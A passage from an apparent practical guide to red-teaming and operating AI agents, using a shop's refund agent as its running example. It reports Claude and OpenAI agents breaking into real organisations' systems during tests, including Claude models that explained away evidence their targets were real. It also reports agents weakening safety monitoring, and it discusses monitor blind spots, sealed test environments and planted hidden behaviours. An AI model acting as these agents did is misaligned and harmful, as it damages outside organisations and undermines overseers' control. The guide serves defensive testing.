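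Bullwinkel and colleagues expect developers to bring prompt injection largely under control without eliminating it, as programmers did with buffer overflows, a once-common flaw in which data spills past the memory set aside for it. This seems optimistic, because a program can measure whether data will fit, but nobody has an equally exact test for whether a sentence is an instruction to the model. Until someone does, the shop should set the agent's permissions as if a fraudster could write its requests.

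## Testing release, operation and the test environment

Suppose the refund agent has passed its tests and is now answering customers. The model stays the same until the shop replaces it, but the shop and its supplier keep changing things around it. A manager might reword the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each customer's message. An engineer might update the program that delivers messages, or the supplier might move the model to different machines. Any of these changes can make a sound model misbehave, and the harm grows until somebody notices and reverses the change.

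Majumdar and colleagues point out that testing before release cannot anticipate every problem, and they want designers to build in monitoring and controls from the start. A red team can test those as well.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who mention it in posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Users who asked about a baseball player's salary, or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, then got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process. The company did not say who had made the change or how. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to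 an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that an xAI co-founder had also blamed an unapproved prompt change for an incident in February.

A simple program could have caught the May change within minutes by repeatedly comparing the prompt in use with the last approved version. The people who can edit the prompt should not be able to switch that program off. xAI instead promised to add extra checks on employees' changes, keep a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publish Grok's prompts. Outsiders can then read the approved prompt, but they can't tell whether it is the one in use.

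The second failure came less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated the code that prepares text for Grok's model, which added a set of discarded instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. The update was live for 16 hours, including at least three after xAI noticed the replies.

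Comparing the stored prompt with the approved one could have missed this fault, because the code added the old instructions afterwards. The comparison has to use the complete text that reaches the model. xAI says it tests each new model alone and then as part of the bot, but this update did not involve a new model. xAI replayed the posts that had triggered Grok's behavior, but only to confirm the repair. A better rule is to replay a few hundred recent conversations, including hostile ones, after any change to the code around the model.

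### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. The complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, so the problem was harder to detect than Grok's, which was obvious to anyone reading its replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults, all in the software and machines that run the models.

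| What went wrong | What users saw | When | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts | Worse answers | From 5 August; repair began on 4 September | Recording which servers answer each test request |
| Some servers had a wrong setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September | Scanning replies for characters that do not belong |
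| New code for choosing the next word exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates code for the chip | Occasional badly chosen words | From late August; reversed on 4 and 12 September | Comparing the fast method of choosing words with an exact one |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. At the original rate, a tester who sent 373 requests, each in a new conversation, would have had a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once. The tester would also have had to record which server replied. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which is partly why Anthropic's quality tests missed the decline.

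The third fault began in August, when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a related problem. They thought they had fixed the cause of that problem, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug. The bug appeared only with certain model settings and certain numbers of requests processed together, and it could vanish when debugging tools were on. A comparison of the two methods would therefore have to run under the same conditions as the live service.

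Anthropic already made spot checks and released changes to a small group first. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made the faults harder to find. Sending invented conversations through the live system all day gives engineers something they can read freely. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems. In its public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

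### Timing detection and rollback

Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, and a faulty update affects 2% of them, or 20,000 an hour. If staff take three hours to find the fault and another hour to reverse the update, it affects 80,000 requests. If they find the fault in half an hour, it affects 30,000. If they still take three hours to find it but reverse the update in ten minutes, the total falls only to about 63,000.

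Releasing the update to 5% of users first would limit the damage to 4,000 requests even with the slower response. But the fault would then affect only one request in 1,000 across the whole service, so staff would have to monitor the trial group separately to see it.

The shop can measure its own times with an unannounced test, in which staff do their real jobs, as in a functional exercise. The rules for planting a fault in a practice training run also apply here. Because this fault is in the live service, the manager invents some customers and limits the fault to their conversations. The clock starts with the first faulty reply and stops when someone reports the fault to a person who can act on it. The results below are invented.

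| Planted fault | Start | Time to report it | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent signs its replies with another shop's name | Tuesday, 10 a.m. | 25 minutes | 12 minutes |
| The same fault | Sunday, 2 a.m. | 7 hours | 55 minutes |
| One reply in 50 gives the wrong deadline for returns | Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Not found in three days | Not tried |
| The monitor stops sending reports | Friday, 5 p.m. | 64 hours | 5 minutes |

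The shop's staff can spot an obvious fault quickly, but only while they are at work. Nobody noticed all weekend that the monitor had gone silent. Testing for a silent monitor has become more important because OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

Having a program send the agent questions about deadlines and check the answers would find the wrong deadline faster than having staff read more replies. If the agent answers 50 complaints an hour, only one reply an hour contains the fault. Staff who read a tenth of the replies would see a faulty one about every ten hours, and even then they might not recognise the fault.

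The rollback needs a separate timed test. The employee on duty restores the previous model, system prompt, code and settings without help from the engineer who made the change. Timing ends only when the system handles test complaints as it did before the change. The team should practise on a test copy and then repeat the rollback on the live system at a quiet hour. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o after its sycophantic update, so the shop also needs a faster measure, such as sending every complaint to a human.

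A rollback can also bring back an old fault, and it cannot recover refunds the agent has already paid. Staff should therefore list everything the bad version did, including any conversations it added to the tuning data. They also need to know in advance who may switch the agent off and how much evidence that person needs.

### Claude models in real companies' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

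All three tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems were off limits. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, and neither company had noticed.

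In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for the evaluation group METR. Anthropic's first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of runs.

| Model | What it did | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, in four runs, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
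| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, where 15 real systems installed it, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

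Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed the break-ins. After the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it changed its mind, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger clues that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about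 their own beliefs.

In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in about 30% of attempts, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the exercise was simulated, which was true this time, so these rates are a poor guide to how often they would attack a real company.

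Both of Anthropic's explanations can be right, because either a closed connection or a more careful model would have prevented these break-ins. The connection is much easier to test than the model's caution. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when researchers tried them on the incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it classified the systems as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor should therefore check network traffic as well as the model's explanation of it.

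Other developers have had incidents similar to Anthropic's. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner also gave a model unintended internet access. Google later confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it then took actions they had not authorised.

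The test should also cover the test environment itself. The threat model diagram should include the machines that run the tests, the contractor who maintains them and every outgoing connection. For example, the refund agent's test copy has a fake payment tool that sends no money. If nobody has replaced its email tool as well, a test of hostile messages could send real customers emails about refunds they never requested.

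### Proving that the test environment is sealed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. A tester can turn them into the following procedure:

1. Close every connection except the one to the model, and keep the keys to the model outside the test environment.
2. Check the seal before each evaluation. Anthropic asks for a check of the configuration. A stronger check is to try to reach a server that the testers own on the public internet, using web requests, name lookups, package downloads and email. The testers should first open one route deliberately and confirm that the attempt succeeds, since a broken test would also find nothing.
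3. Ask the model to look for weaknesses in the configuration and then to try to escape. It should stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the test takes place without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment.
4. Confirm that the model can complete the task. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to the real company.
5. State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
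6. Monitor the model's actions and network traffic during the run, and stop the run if it goes beyond the agreed limits.

Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, says in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) that nobody should make an AI system responsible for containing itself. The third step comes close to doing that, because a model that found a way out might not report it. The second sealed environment and the testers' own server are there in case it doesn't.

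No test can prove that an environment has no way out. A check of known routes would have found the open connection in Irregular's tests, but not the previously unknown flaw through which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found no model that had broken out of its own test software. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

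### The Medicare breach and the late warning

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or other personal information.

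Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in the Australian parliament.

| Event | Date | Delay since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
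| The agency's security staff find the email | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 4 days |

The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox.

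In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response. It had waited to report to the government because it wanted to give a full account, but it accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff for an urgent review, which an unannounced test could check.

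A first warning to an affected organisation should include which system the agent reached, when, by what route, and what it may have taken or changed. With these facts, the organisation can start looking for damage without knowing why the model attacked it. An explanation of the causes can follow, because early accounts are often wrong. Anthropic published its explanation within a week of finding its first three incidents, then had to revise it and add a fourth incident.

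The duty to report can also be unclear. OpenAI decided that its agent's contact with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Companies should write such criteria, and say who will apply them, before an incident, so that staff do not have to invent a rule while their employer has a reason to stay quiet.

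The shop can test its own reporting on a Friday evening. The manager gives the employee on duty an invented finding that the agent has opened 40 customer records at the payment company. The manager times how long the employee takes to decide that the company needs a warning, and then how long it takes to reach someone there who can act. Sending an email doesn't count as reaching someone. The manager should arrange the test with one person at the payment company beforehand and make sure the warning is clearly marked as a drill, or the company might cut off the shop's real payments.

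In a second test, someone posing as a customer writes to the shop's general mailbox to say that the agent has shown her another person's order. The manager measures how long the message takes to reach an employee who can switch the agent off. If the shop reads that mailbox only on weekdays, a warning sent on Friday night could wait until Monday while the agent keeps showing customers each other's orders.

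## Turning findings into fixes and estimating what was missed

Suppose a tester mistypes an order number in her complaint, and the refund agent tells her the address of the stranger who placed that order. Reporting this protects nobody until the shop confirms the fault, decides how urgent it is, repairs it and checks the repair. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming that lacks these steps "performative".

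### Confirming the fault

A second tester tries to reproduce the fault. The agent's answers vary, so she sends the same complaint 200 times, each in a new conversation. The agent reveals the address 6 times, a measured rate of 3%, and the true rate probably lies between 1% and 6%. She records the exact message, the versions of the model and system prompt, the settings, both counts, and who or what judged the replies.

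A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a fault with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 392 attempts. They chose 392 because an earlier comparison of two attacks on one model counted one attack as successful if the most promising of 392 responses complied, and the other only if a single response did. The reported success rates were 89% and 31% respectively.

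The judge can also distort the rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and an automatic judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. The shop should therefore have a person check some of the judge's decisions on every version it compares.

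AI testers can produce more reports than staff have time to confirm. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and added 8 models without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra, which had access only to the models' predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But 60% of its 1,089 checkable reports failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass, and only 15% of the checkable reports had no basis in the model. Staff who receive such reports will spend more time ranking small faults than dismissing invented ones.

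### Ranking and assigning it

To rank a fault, the shop needs to know how often it will occur in use. In an invented example, if customers mistype an order number 400 times a month, a 3% failure rate would reveal about 12 addresses a month.

| Finding | In tests | In a month of use | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reveals a stranger's address | 6 of 200 attempts | About 12 times | Nobody can undo it | Repair before release |
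| Payment tool refunds the same order twice | Every attempt | Rarely, until a fraudster notices | Up to £200 each time | Repair before release |
| Agent quotes last year's deadline for returns | 1 reply in 50 | About 700 times | The shop can apologise and accept the goods | Correct within two weeks |
| Agent answers an insult rudely | 1 insult in 500 | About once | Mild embarrassment | Accept, and review in March |

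The wrong deadline is by far the most common of these faults, but the shop can correct it afterwards. The double refund is rare but ranks high because a fraudster who finds it will repeat it.

Each finding then needs one named owner and a date. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. This keeps the testers independent, but a finding can get lost between the two teams or sit on a list, as LiteLLM's leaked master key did. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not deal with every risk its red team identifies. If the shop leaves a fault unfixed, it should record who accepted the risk and when that decision expires.

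### Repairing the cause and retesting

The shop could stop the agent from revealing addresses in two ways. A filter on its outputs could block any reply containing an address that is not the customer's own. Alternatively, engineers could limit the agent's permissions, so that the order database returns only orders belonging to the customer who has signed in. The model cannot reveal an address it never receives. Testers try each repair on a test copy, with these invented results:

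| Test | No repair | Output filter | Database limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complaint: addresses revealed in 200 attempts | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded complaints: addresses revealed in 1,000 attempts | 34 | 11 | 0 |
| Ordinary complaints decided correctly, out of 500 | 468 | 449 | 467 |
| Complaints about gifts decided correctly, out of 50 | 46 | 44 | 5 |

The filter stops the original complaint but misses replies such as "the flat above the bakery in Mill Lane". It also blocks some harmless replies about parcels sent to a customer's workplace. The database limit stops every leak in the test but prevents the agent from helping people who received a gift, because the order is in the giver's name. The shop could print on each gift slip a code that opens only that order, then run all four tests again.

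The retest needs enough attempts to reveal the original fault. If the agent still fails 3% of the time, 20 attempts have a 54% chance of showing no failure, so a useless repair would pass more often than not. About 100 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The shop should then add the test to those it repeats after every update.

The outdated deadline, by contrast, came from old complaints in the agent's tuning data. A filter that replaces the old number could go live this afternoon, but it would also change correct replies about last year's orders. Removing or correcting the old complaints and retraining the agent takes longer but fixes the cause. The shop could use the filter in the meantime and set a date for removing it.

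Safety fixes often make a model refuse too much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites a model that would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. Microsoft alternated rounds of attack and repair when it prepared its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders working together continually may do better than a single round of testing, partly because a fix can create a new risk.

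### When a flaw affects several companies

Suppose the testers find an odd sentence that makes the agent ignore its instructions, and the sentence also works on the supplier's original model and on models from two other developers. If the shop tells only its supplier, the other developers' customers remain exposed.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and others proposed a system for such cases in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Majumdar and colleagues summarise. Testers would fill in a standard flaw report. Developers would promise protection, known as a safe harbour, to testers who follow agreed rules in good faith. A coordination centre would send each report to the organisations subscribed to its subject. Meta, for example, could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

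*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that testers still had to work out where to send a report. The researchers compared 12 reporting systems, only three of which accepted anonymous reports. One OpenAI form had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Most systems recorded the model's name but not the version, the product in which the tester used it, or the tester's location, all of which developers need. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

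Their own system, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and produces one report that a tester can send to several developers, security agencies and public databases. It does not store reports by default, because a central list of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. For sexual images of children, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence, it directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report. Several organisations have agreed to receive reports, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. They still consider safe harbour essential, because a form cannot protect testers from legal action.

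The shop should also tell each developer when it intends to publish. Researchers who made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data told OpenAI about the flaw and published 90 days later. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after the researchers published. A fixed date gives developers time to repair a flaw without letting them keep it secret indefinitely.

### Planting faults to estimate what remains

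Even after dealing with every finding, the shop does not know how many faults its testers missed. It can estimate the number by planting known faults, much as its data team planted complaints about an imaginary kettle.

Suppose a manager plants 20 faults in a test copy of the product. The testers, who haven't been told what the faults are, find 12 of them (60%) and 9 real faults. If they have also found 60% of the real faults, there are 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 in total, and about 6 remain. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) traces the method to Mills's 1972 work on errors in computer programs.

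Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate. If testers find 12 of the 20, their true success rate could be from about 39% to 78%, which would leave about 3 to 14 real faults undiscovered. That range doesn't account for chance in how many real faults they found.

The estimate also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose the product has 10 easy faults, of which testers find 80%, and 10 hard ones, of which they find 10%. They would find 8 + 1 = 9 real faults, as before, but 11 would remain instead of 6, and 9 of those would be hard. The manager has to think of a clever failure, such as an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test, before planting it. Real failures that nobody has thought of are probably harder to find than anything the manager plants.

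Experience with software supports this worry. Aurigemma and Panko report that the method has worked for estimating how many easy errors remain in programs but has failed for difficult ones. They also describe an experiment in which 65 people searched a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors. On average, 58% noticed that a formula omitted a variable, but only 2% noticed a fault in the handling of dates.

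Aurigemma and Panko's own study used errors that students had made by accident. People found these about as often as people in earlier studies had found planted errors. But two checking programs were almost useless on them, although the best program in one earlier study had caught 84% of planted errors. The studies used different programs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that tests with planted faults may overstate the ability of automated testers more than that of human ones.

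The way a developer plants faults in an AI model also affects how many are found, and so the estimate of how many real faults were missed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. With its best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 58% of runs overall. Its success rate was about 85% on the models trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on those trained on conversations. If testers had found 9 real faults, a rate of 85% would suggest that fewer than 2 remained, while a rate of 31% would suggest about 20.

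Some planted faults do not work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller models from the same collection and found that only 7 clearly showed their intended behaviour. If 5 of the shop's 20 planted faults had no effect, its testers found 12 of the 15 that worked, and the estimate of remaining faults falls from 6 to about 2. The manager should also avoid putting many faults in one place when the tester is an AI model. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of weaknesses in C programs that had one each, but only 46% when each program had nine. Newer models may do better.

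The shop can make its planted faults more realistic by restoring old ones that earlier tests missed and customers later found. It can also compare two teams that work separately. If one team finds 10 real faults, the other finds 9, and 6 are the same, the second team has found 60% of the first team's faults. If its 9 faults are also 60% of all the faults, the total is again 15. This method doesn't require inventing faults, but its estimate will be too low if both teams find the same easy ones. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says the method needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results.

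All these methods count faults. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that a count does not measure how likely a customer is to encounter a fault. Six faults that each appear once in a million conversations may matter less than one that appears every day.

### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024 *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argued that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every AI risk comes close to security theater, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. It examined six exercises, five by AI companies on their own models and one at DEF CON. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published examples of what the testers had found, and none gave its full cost. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes for a task concentrated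 on failures that were easy to produce. Readers often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

The release of all six models is weak evidence of theater. The survey relied on public reports and news stories, which are less likely to cover a model that a company quietly abandoned. A developer can also reasonably release a model after fixing it. The survey's stronger point is that a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend stopping a release, and outside testers usually cannot stop one.

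Defenders of red-teaming can point out that the survey itself credits every exercise with finding harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seem to have missed. Chouldechova and colleagues add that much red-teaming is meant to prove that a failure can happen, not to measure how often it does. Singh and colleagues value prompting but want red teams to also examine the organisation that builds a model, and they argue that public events teach people how these systems fail. These replies justify red-teaming, but they don't justify telling customers that a product is safe because a red team has tested it.

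A company that wants to make such a claim has to publish enough for readers to check it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* asks for at least the resources used, the results measured against goals set in advance, the repairs, and any other tests of the same system. To meet the whole charge, the shop's report should contain:

- the version and parts of the product that the testers examined, the threat model, and what they left out;
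- the testers' time, budget and access, and who chose them;
- the result that would have stopped the release, fixed before testing began, and who had the power to stop it;
- each kind of failure, with the number of attempts and how the testers judged them;
- each repair, its retest and any damage it did;
- each fault the shop left alone, who accepted it and until when;
- how many planted faults the testers found, and what kind they were.

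The shop can withhold the wording of an attack that still works, as long as it says so and gives a date for publishing it.

Reporting had improved only in places by 2026. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues listed how to standardize the communication of methods and findings as an open question. A year later, Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often defined success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the released code. By June 2026 testers could use FLARE-AI's common form, but Longpre and colleagues wrote that the standards bodies ISO and ETSI were still working on standards for reporting flaws, and judged AI to be "decades behind" other software in this respect. Governments were beginning to require companies to report incidents, but such a requirement does not oblige a company to fix a fault that its red team found before any incident.

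## Designing a tabletop exercise

The planted-fault estimate suggested that about six real faults remained in the refund agent. If one reaches customers, the loss will depend partly on how long the staff take to agree on whose job it is to stop it. A tabletop exercise gives them a chance to settle this in advance.

### Choosing a format

US emergency planners separate exercises in which people talk, such as tabletop exercises, from exercises in which they act. The second group consists of drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) explains how to plan the two formats that single organisations often use. NIST, the US standards agency, published it as SP 800-84.

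| | Tabletop exercise | Functional exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Discuss what they would do | Carry out their duties in a simulated setting |
| Length | Two to eight hours | Several hours to several days |
| When planning starts | One month ahead, or three for a complex exercise | Three to six months ahead |
| Who runs it | A facilitator and a note-taker | A director, controllers, note-takers and people who play outsiders |
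| What it can reveal | Gaps in the plan and confusion about roles | Whether people can carry out the plan |

According to the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types*, functional exercises run in real time but usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment. Full-scale exercises involve several organisations and typically need the most resources. For the shop, a full-scale exercise would mean switching off the live agent on a working Saturday, sending every complaint to human staff and having the payment company take part.

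A four-hour tabletop exercise with ten players and three organisers takes 52 hours of staff time, plus the planning. A functional exercise with 20 people over two eight-hour days takes 320. The tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may switch the agent off, but it doesn't test whether the switch works, because the engineer only says she would press it.

Grance and colleagues recommend training people first, then holding a tabletop exercise, then a functional one. FEMA's *HSEEP manual* (2020), the US doctrine for emergency exercises, also calls for increasing complexity but does not require a fixed order of formats. The shop has a good reason to hold its tabletop exercise after its unannounced test. Nobody reported an obvious fault for seven hours on a Sunday morning during that test, and participants could now use the discussion to find out why.

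*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project, recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time. But the planner's handbook from CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, assumes at least three months of preparation, so a company that followed both would have no break between finishing one exercise and planning the next. One large exercise and three short ones a year would be more realistic, since Grance and colleagues allow a month for simple exercises.

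### From one decision to a set of injects

Designers first choose one decision or plan to test. The shop chooses its plan for stopping refunds on a weekend, and wants to know who may stop them and on what evidence. FEMA advises basing objectives on risk and involving senior leaders early. Their support matters because the exercise may show that a manager has to give up some authority to whoever is on duty.

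*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda et al., 2026) draws lessons from 25 exercises with 743 trainees. It found that designers who relied on intuition tended to cover topics that interested them instead of gaps that trainees faced. Not all of the paper's lessons may apply to a company, because they come from trainees' questionnaires and instructors' discussions, and most of the trainees were undergraduates. Still, designers can easily avoid relying on intuition alone by reviewing past incidents and red-team findings before they write the story.

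The next step is to work out who would actually make the decision. CoSAI offers a sample list of roles that a company can adapt. In this extract, "decides" marks the role with final authority and "acts" marks the role that does the work.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal staff | Communications staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Decides | Acts | Hear about it | Hear about it |
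| Investigate the fault | Gives advice | Decides and acts | Hear about it | Hear about it |
| Take the model offline | Decides | Acts | Give advice | Hear about it |
| Speak to outsiders | Gives advice | Hears about it | Decide | Act |

The shop should replace these titles with the names of the people on duty on a particular Saturday. If it has nobody to list as incident commander, that gap is a finding it can record before the exercise starts.

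CISA wants players who are authorised to speak for their part of the organisation. It excludes the planners from playing, since they know what is coming. Grance and colleagues would start with separate sessions for senior managers and operational staff, because their responsibilities differ, and combine them later. That suits a large company, but the shop should put both groups in one room from the start, because the handover from the engineer to the manager is the part most likely to fail.

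The scenario should come from the threat model and, where possible, from a fault that testers have found. The shop's red team found that the payment tool would refund the same order twice, so the scenario can be short. Customers discover the double refund on a busy Saturday and tell their friends. Grance and colleagues prefer short scenarios because players often spend their time picking a long one apart.

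The planners then write the injects. For functional exercises, Grance and colleagues recommend recording when each message arrives, who sends and receives it, how it is delivered, its exact words, and how the players should respond. The same records work for a tabletop exercise. The table summarizes the shop's invented injects.

| Time | Inject | Question | Outcome sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:40 p.m. | A customer tells the call centre that she has received the same £150 refund twice | Whom do you tell? | The news reaches a person who can act, not only a queue of tickets |
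| 6:00 p.m. | The payment company warns the engineer of 60 double refunds since noon | Is this an incident, and who declares it? | Someone declares it without waiting for the cause |
| 6:15 p.m. | The manager who can approve a shutdown does not answer her phone | What may you do without her? | A deputy takes over, or the players find that the plan names none |
| 6:30 p.m. | The head of sales asks the deputy to keep the agent running until a sale ends at midnight | What do you stop, and what do you leave on? | The deputy decides, knowing the cost of each choice, and records the reason |
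| 8:00 p.m. | A journalist asks whether the shop's AI is giving money away | Who approves the answer? | The press officer sends an accurate reply that the engineer has checked |

The second inject lets the players work out the cost of a delay. Sixty refunds of £150 in six hours is £1,500 an hour, so waiting until midnight would cost about £9,000 more, even if the trick spread no further. The deputy might still decide to keep the chat running and stop only the refunds.

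The planners also need to prepare for a group that does something unexpected. Vykopal and colleagues observed that designers naturally think about what happens next in the story and find it hard to plan for an expected action that never happens. If the shop's engineer stops all refunds at 5:45, most of the injects no longer make sense. The facilitator could then read out a spare inject in which 35 customers with valid claims are waiting for money and one of them can't pay for a train home. The group then has to decide when it is safe to restart refunds.

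In a four-hour afternoon, the briefing, a break and the closing discussion might take 90 minutes, leaving 150 for play. If ten players each speak for two minutes and the facilitator needs five minutes to introduce each inject, there is time for six injects. The shop has written five, which leaves time for one long argument. CISA recommends giving the facilitator about half a dozen extra questions in case a discussion ends early, and leaving them out of the players' copies.

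Finally, the planners appoint evaluators, who record what the players decide and whether it matches the plan. CISA distinguishes evaluators from observers, who mostly watch and may offer expertise if the facilitator asks. The evaluators need the "outcome sought" column before the exercise starts. For the third inject, an evaluator would note who took over, how quickly, and whether anyone consulted the plan or deferred to the loudest person.

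### CISA's poisoned email filter

CISA used many of these elements in June 2024, when its partnership with private companies, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, held its first tabletop exercise on an AI incident. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes a three-module scenario in which hackers got past an AI agent that an organisation had customised to protect its email. The organisation had tuned the agent on a poisoned public dataset, and its employees had also downloaded a malicious copy of a chat model. The scenario ran from day 1 to day 64.

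The plot tests several kinds of preparation at once.

| Event | What a company has to work out | What it needs to have ready |
|---|---|---|
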